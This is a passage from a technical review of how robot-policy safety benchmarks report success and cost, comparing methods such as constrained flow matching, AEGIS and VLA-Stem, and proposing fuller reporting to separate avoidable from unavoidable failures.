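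A benchmark that keeps only solvable tasks can't show how often genuine conflicts occur in real homes. Filtering with a planner also removes scenes that are too hard for it to solve, which may be the cluttered ones where safety matters most. It would be better to keep the undecided scenes and report them separately.

Changing a task's limits can also invalidate an earlier feasibility check. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) builds test scenarios by tightening the limits on existing manipulation tasks. It caps contact force, requires a minimum clearance around fragile objects, puts a boundary near the edge of the table and keeps two arms a minimum distance apart. Any of these changes can make a solvable task infeasible. A recorded route that passes 3 cm from a vase shows that the clearance limit can be met if it is 2 cm, but not if it is 5 cm. The designer therefore has to check the old recordings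 against the new limits and search for a new solution to any task where they fail.

No published VLA study seems to have estimated the minimum cost of success before training and set its budget accordingly. SafeVLA's budget, for example, was a fixed share of an unsafe policy's cost. The lowest-cost successful route that a planner finds in each of the 200 navigation test houses would give an upper bound on the minimum cost of success there. If the planner succeeded in at least 86.5% of the houses at an average cost below 1.16, a robot with the planner's information could match SafeVLA's best-known success rate within the strictest budget that Zhang and colleagues tried. A higher average cost would not show whether the robot could do so.

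## How much of a reported trade-off was avoidable

Papers on robot policies usually report two averages, a success rate and a cost. When a budget lowers both, the averages don't show whether the budget or the training caused the drop in success. To tell, a reader also needs the best success rate that any policy could reach within the same budget.

### Splitting the loss

Suppose a robot trained on the cup example ends up with a success rate of 0.65 at a cost of 0.5, where the best policy would reach 0.8. If p is the robot's own success rate, and p* and V(b) are again full success and the best success rate within a budget of b, its loss splits into two parts:

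$$p^*-p=\underbrace{p^*-V(b)}_{\text{unavoidable}}+\underbrace{V(b)-p}_{\text{avoidable}},\qquad 0.35=0.20+0.15.$$

The robot's cost was avoidable too. Since 70% of kitchens are clear, some policy succeeds 65% of the time at zero cost. An engineer could therefore raise the success rate to 80% at the same cost, cut the cost to zero at the same success rate, or choose something in between.

We can calculate V(0.5) here only because the example tells us how many kitchens are blocked. With a different share of blocked kitchens, the same two averages would mean something else:

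| Share of kitchens blocked | Best success at a cost of 0.5 | Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 45% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |

A robot running a poor policy in easy kitchens (first row) would have the same published figures, 0.65 and 0.5, as one running the best possible policy in hard kitchens (last row).

None of the studies discussed below reports V(b), but comparing methods can give a lower bound on it. If another robot succeeds 72% of the time in the same kitchens at a cost of 0.5 or less, V(0.5) is at least 0.72, so at least 0.07 of the first robot's loss was avoidable.

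### What the averages hide

Cost falls when a robot does less. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* trains simulated cars under a cost budget of 25, with and without an extra reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. In the densest traffic, the extra reward cut the share of episodes with a cost above 100 from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the share of episodes with no cost and a return below 20 rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, and the paper concedes that the lower cost may partly reflect less active cars. If we leave those episodes out, the share with a cost above 100 falls only from 33% to 27%, so about half of the improvement disappears. (This is a rough correction, since the cars may have held back in exactly the scenes where they would otherwise have crashed.)

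The average return also improved, from −653 to −468, but this doesn't rule out idleness, because a parked car scores about zero and so would also raise the average. On a racing track in the same paper, none of the cars completed even one stage of the route, and a lower cost mostly meant that the car had travelled less far.

Studies also differ in whether they count a task completed with a violation as a success. If a study reports completion and collisions separately, readers can still work out a range for the rate of safe success. For example, suppose a robot completes the task in 90% of episodes and avoids collisions in 80%. Collisions occur in the other 20%, so even if the robot completed the task in all of those, its safe success rate would be 70%. The rate can be no higher than 80%, the share of episodes without collisions.

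### Constrained flow matching and AEGIS

This estimate is useful for *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026), which compares two ways to steer the same VLA policy, π0.5, around an obstacle. The policy plans ten actions at a time, starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. AEGIS, a safety filter by Hu and colleagues, corrects each action only after the policy has finished the plan.

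Constrained flow matching corrects the plan while the network is still refining it. After each refinement step, the method predicts where the ten actions would take the gripper. If the gripper would come too close to the obstacle, or approach it too fast, the method makes the smallest change to the actions that prevents this, and the network continues refining the changed plan. The arm can therefore start to turn while the obstacle is still some distance away, and the network can adapt the rest of the movement to the detour.

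Across all SafeLIBERO tasks, the new method completed 81.6% of episodes and avoided collisions in 82.8%, compared with 68.1% and 77.9% for AEGIS. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The ranges for safe success below follow from the published completion and collision-avoidance rates.

| Task and level | Flow matching: completed, collision-free | AEGIS: completed, collision-free | Flow matching: safe success | AEGIS: safe success |
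|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task 1, Level I | 84%, 82% | 76%, 78% | 66–82% | 54–76% |
| Long task 1, Level II | 90%, 80% | 48%, 94% | 70–80% | 42–48% |
| Object task 2, Level I | 84%, 100% | 92%, 32% | 84% | 24–32% |
| Object task 3, Level I | 96%, 46% | 74%, 78% | 42–46% | 52–74% |
| Spatial task 1, Level II | 70%, 90% | 88%, 86% | 60–70% | 74–86% |

In Long task 1, the arm puts a can of soup and a box of cream cheese into a basket. At Level II, constrained flow matching has a safe success rate at least 22 points higher than AEGIS's, although the published figures look like a trade-off because it completes far more episodes but also collides in more of them (20% compared with 6%). At least 22 points of AEGIS's shortfall were therefore avoidable, subject to sampling error. Nearly all the per-task percentages are even numbers, so each probably comes from 50 episodes, which would make a 22-point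 gap a little over two standard errors. At Level I the ranges overlap, so the figures don't settle which method is better.

The Level I result also suggests that some of the shortfall reported in *SafeDojo* may have been avoidable. The best of the seven methods tested there reached a safe success rate of only 40% on what appears to be the same task, whereas constrained flow matching reached at least 66%. If the two papers count collisions in the same way, at least 26 of the 60 percentage points separating the best method from a perfect score were avoidable. The papers may count collisions differently, because English and colleagues' simulator detects them from where objects end up and so could miss a light touch that moves nothing.

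Object task 3 shows that a weak policy can make a feasible task look impossible. Without a filter, π0.5 never completed it at Level I and collided in every episode. AEGIS used the same network and completed the task safely in at least 52% of episodes, so the obstacle did not rule out a safe path. Constrained flow matching completed the task most often, in 96% of episodes, but fewer than half of those completions can have been safe. English and colleagues suspect that the simple shape they use for the gripper underestimates the clearance it needs around some objects.

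Constrained flow matching gets the obstacle's position from the simulator, so a policy that must locate the obstacle with cameras may not perform as well.

### Comparing the same scenes

English and colleagues don't state whether both methods faced the same layouts. Comparing averages only requires layouts from the same source, but results on identical layouts can also show which failures were avoidable. Suppose two robots each attempt the same ten layouts, and one succeeds safely in layouts 1 to 6 and the other in layouts 5 to 10. Every layout then has a safe solution, so every failure by either robot was avoidable. The averages alone would not show this, because both robots could also average 60% if four of the layouts had no safe solution.

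If any method succeeds safely in a scene, every other method's failure there was avoidable, at least for a robot with the same body and information. Nguyen and colleagues' search for an apple was a small example. If every method fails, we can't tell whether the failures were avoidable.

### Failures without a collision

Examining the failures can show what went wrong even without a witness for each scene. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare a version of AEGIS with their own method, in which a small second policy controls the arm. This policy treats the VLA policy's planned path as a guide, so it can wait or make a detour before continuing. Zou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, first without obstacles, then with fixed ones and finally with moving ones. Both methods used the same π0.5 network and the true positions of the obstacles.

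They count an episode as a success only if it includes no collision, so every episode has one of three outcomes. With fixed obstacles, and 3,200 attempts at picking up a cube, the results were:

| Method | Safe success | Collision | Failure without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, extended to protect the arm | 15% | 23% | 62% |
| VLA-Stem | 52% | 23% | 25% |

The collision rates are the same, but AEGIS fails without a collision far more often. The second row shows that at least 37 points of the loss were avoidable, although the AEGIS row alone would suggest a severe conflict, in which the arm can avoid the obstacles only by giving up the cube. Avoiding that loss took about 82 million simulated steps of extra training per run, whereas AEGIS needs none.

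Zou and colleagues inspected the episodes in which AEGIS failed without colliding. Small corrections close to the cube often spoiled the grasp. When a large obstacle blocked the way, the filter pushed the arm so far from its usual path that the VLA policy couldn't recover. With moving obstacles, the task often failed before the arm reached the obstacle, and they attribute part of the low collision rate to these early failures. All of these failures could occur even when a safe route exists. Zou and colleagues don't count the failures from each cause, so we can't tell how many of the 62 points each one explains.

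VLA-Stem picks up the cube 73% of the time in tests without obstacles, so a lack of skill probably explains 27 of the 48 percentage points by which it falls short of 100% with obstacles. The obstacles account for the other 21, and some of that loss could come from a genuine conflict between the task and safety. Zou and colleagues checked that the obstacles fitted in the workspace and didn't overlap, but they don't mention checking that each layout left a safe route.

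One of their control experiments also shows why a low collision rate should be compared with that of a robot that does nothing. They trained a version without the VLA policy's planned path. It never picked up the cube, but it would rank above the full method on collisions alone. It collided in 13% of episodes with fixed obstacles and 2% of those with moving ones, compared with 23% and 31% for the full method.

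### Unsafe successes in existing benchmarks

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often current policies complete ordinary tasks unsafely. They ran existing policies on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks, and scored the recordings for eight kinds of violation. These include contact forces above 200 newtons, pushing a bystander object by more than 5 mm and tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees. They dropped a check if the task requires the robot to fail it, such as the tilt check when the arm has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

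Fifteen tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, and 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of each policy's *successful* episodes included a violation.

These figures show how often the policies broke the limits, but not how many of those violations were unavoidable. That depends partly on where the limits are set. When Fan and colleagues raised the force limit to 500 newtons, the average share of kitchen successes with a violation fell from 46% to 26%, and at 100 newtons it rose to 71%. Some violations may therefore be unavoidable at one limit but easy to avoid at another.

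Five policies tested on the same kitchen starting states had success rates from 43% to 82%, but the unsafe share of their successes stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%. The share could be this steady because the kitchens create a genuine conflict between the task and safety. It could also reflect a fault common to all five policies, since Fan and colleagues point out that current training does not penalize an unsafe route to the goal.

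Fan and colleagues also looked for tasks where even the safest policy succeeds unsafely. For each of 58 tasks, they calculated the share of each policy's successes that included a violation, and took the lowest. It was zero in 32 tasks, at least 20% in 15 and above 50% in 4. In one of those four, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy included a violation. That task is the best candidate in the data for a genuine conflict, although they caution that the figure doesn't prove the violation unavoidable.

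A figure of zero also needs careful reading, because a policy that completed a task only once, and safely, is enough to bring the task's figure down to zero. That one run shows that the task can be done safely from its starting state, but other starting states may be harder.

#### Eight attempts from the same start

The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting states. It completed the task in 1,577 of the 1,600 runs, but 202 of those successes were unsafe, almost always because the arm had pushed another object. In 170 of the 202 cases, π0.5 also succeeded safely in another run from the same starting state. So at least 84% of the unsafe successes were avoidable without any new skill, since only the random numbers differed between runs.

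The other 32 are undecided. In one task, all of the policy's successes from three starting states were unsafe. It made only eight attempts from each, so its true chance of a safe success from such a state could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level, and another policy might do better.

Fan and colleagues then trained the policy on pairs of runs from the same start, one safe and one unsafe, to favour the safe one. On new starting states, unsafe successes fell from 14.5% of episodes to 8.2%, averaged over three training runs, while total success fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%. At least some of the unsafe behaviour was therefore caused by flaws in the original training.

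In the main tests, 17 of the 22,500 episodes were already in violation before the robot moved. They came from two starting states. No policy can meet a limit of zero violations from those states, so the limit is infeasible in the strict sense, but these episodes make up less than 0.1% of the total.

In the main tests, nearly all 18 tabletop policies faced the same 800 starting states, so anyone with the episode records could still count the states in which at least one policy succeeded safely. The failures in those states were avoidable, and researchers could then use a planner mainly on the remaining states.

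Inactivity is unlikely to distort these results much. Fan and colleagues found that robots that never touched anything accounted for none of the safe failures in most tests and at most 7.2% in any test. Violations were also more common in failed episodes (58%) than in successful ones (22%).

### Matched pairs

A robot that fails a task in a cluttered kitchen may be unable to do it anywhere. *ConflictVLA-Bench* deals with a similar problem by pairing each of its 1,413 altered tasks with the original, valid task, which has the same starting state. The altered tasks are impossible by construction, for example because the instruction names an object that isn't there. The benchmark analyses a robot's failure on an altered task only if the robot completed the original, which shows that it had the skill.

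Comparing impossible tasks with their valid twins can show that a model only appears more cautious. When a model called π0-FAST was told to check its instructions before acting, it completed the original task 20.8 points less often in the impossible versions. Its success on the valid twins also fell, by 38.8 points, so the prompt had mostly disrupted the model rather than improved its judgement. Similarly, a robot trained under a cost budget may leave the cup in blocked kitchens because it has learned to protect the glasses, or because training has made it worse at fetching cups in any kitchen.

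*ConflictVLA-Bench* also records how the arm moves, to distinguish failing a task from declining it. In the pairs where a model completed the twin and failed the impossible version, the arm still got 59% to 74% as much closer to its original target as it did in the twin, depending on the model, so most of those failures weren't refusals. A study of cost budgets could use the same measurement to tell a robot that stops short of the glasses from one that reaches for the cup and misses.

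The conflicts in this benchmark are false instructions, not cost budgets, but the design would carry over. The twin of a blocked kitchen is the same kitchen with the glasses moved aside. If success means fetching the cup without touching a glass, the results would read as follows:

| Glasses moved aside | Glasses in place | Safe route with the glasses in place | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | known or unknown | the robot lacks the skill |
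| succeeds | fails | known | avoidable failure |
| succeeds | fails | unknown | undecided |
| succeeds | fails | proved impossible | genuine conflict, if the robot could fetch the cup by touching a glass |

The twin separates lack of skill from the effect of the glasses, but it can't fill in the third column.

A benchmark designer could build that answer into the scenes. For the 8 cm gripper in the previous section, the only way to the cup could be a 12 cm gap between the glasses in one scene and a 6 cm gap in another. A robot that has learned the right lesson fetches the cup through the wide gap and leaves it behind the narrow one. If it leaves the cup in both, its low cost says nothing about a conflict. (The designer would have to confirm that the arm can use the 12 cm gap, because the elbow may not fit even if the gripper does.)

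### What a study should report

Most of the uncertainty in these comparisons would disappear if authors published a little more than two averages. The minimum is probably this:

- The outcome of every episode, with its scene, its cost and whether the robot completed the task. Other researchers could then test new methods on the same scenes and add to the list of scenes with a known safe solution.
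- The safe success rate. A range such as 54% to 76% is often too wide to settle anything, and the authors already have the data to replace it with one number.
- The cost of a robot that stands still in the same scenes. A trained policy that hardly improves on its success has learned little except to stop.
- The share of scenes with a witness, the share that someone has proved impossible and the share that remains undecided.
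- Results at several budgets, with success and measured cost at each. Zhang and colleagues' test of three budgets for SafeVLA is a good start.

A range of budgets can reveal avoidable loss even without a new method. Suppose an engineer trains three policies on the cup task. The first succeeds 62% of the time at no cost, the second 65% at a cost of 0.5 and the third 95% at a cost of 1.5. A robot that tossed a weighted coin before each episode, using the third policy one time in three and the first policy otherwise, would have an average cost of 0.5 and a success rate of

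$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.62+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.95=0.73.$$

The second policy's rate of 65% is therefore at least 8 percentage points below what the engineer could already achieve. The highest achievable rate at that cost is 80%, so this check detects about half of the avoidable loss. The check applies only to budgets on average cost.
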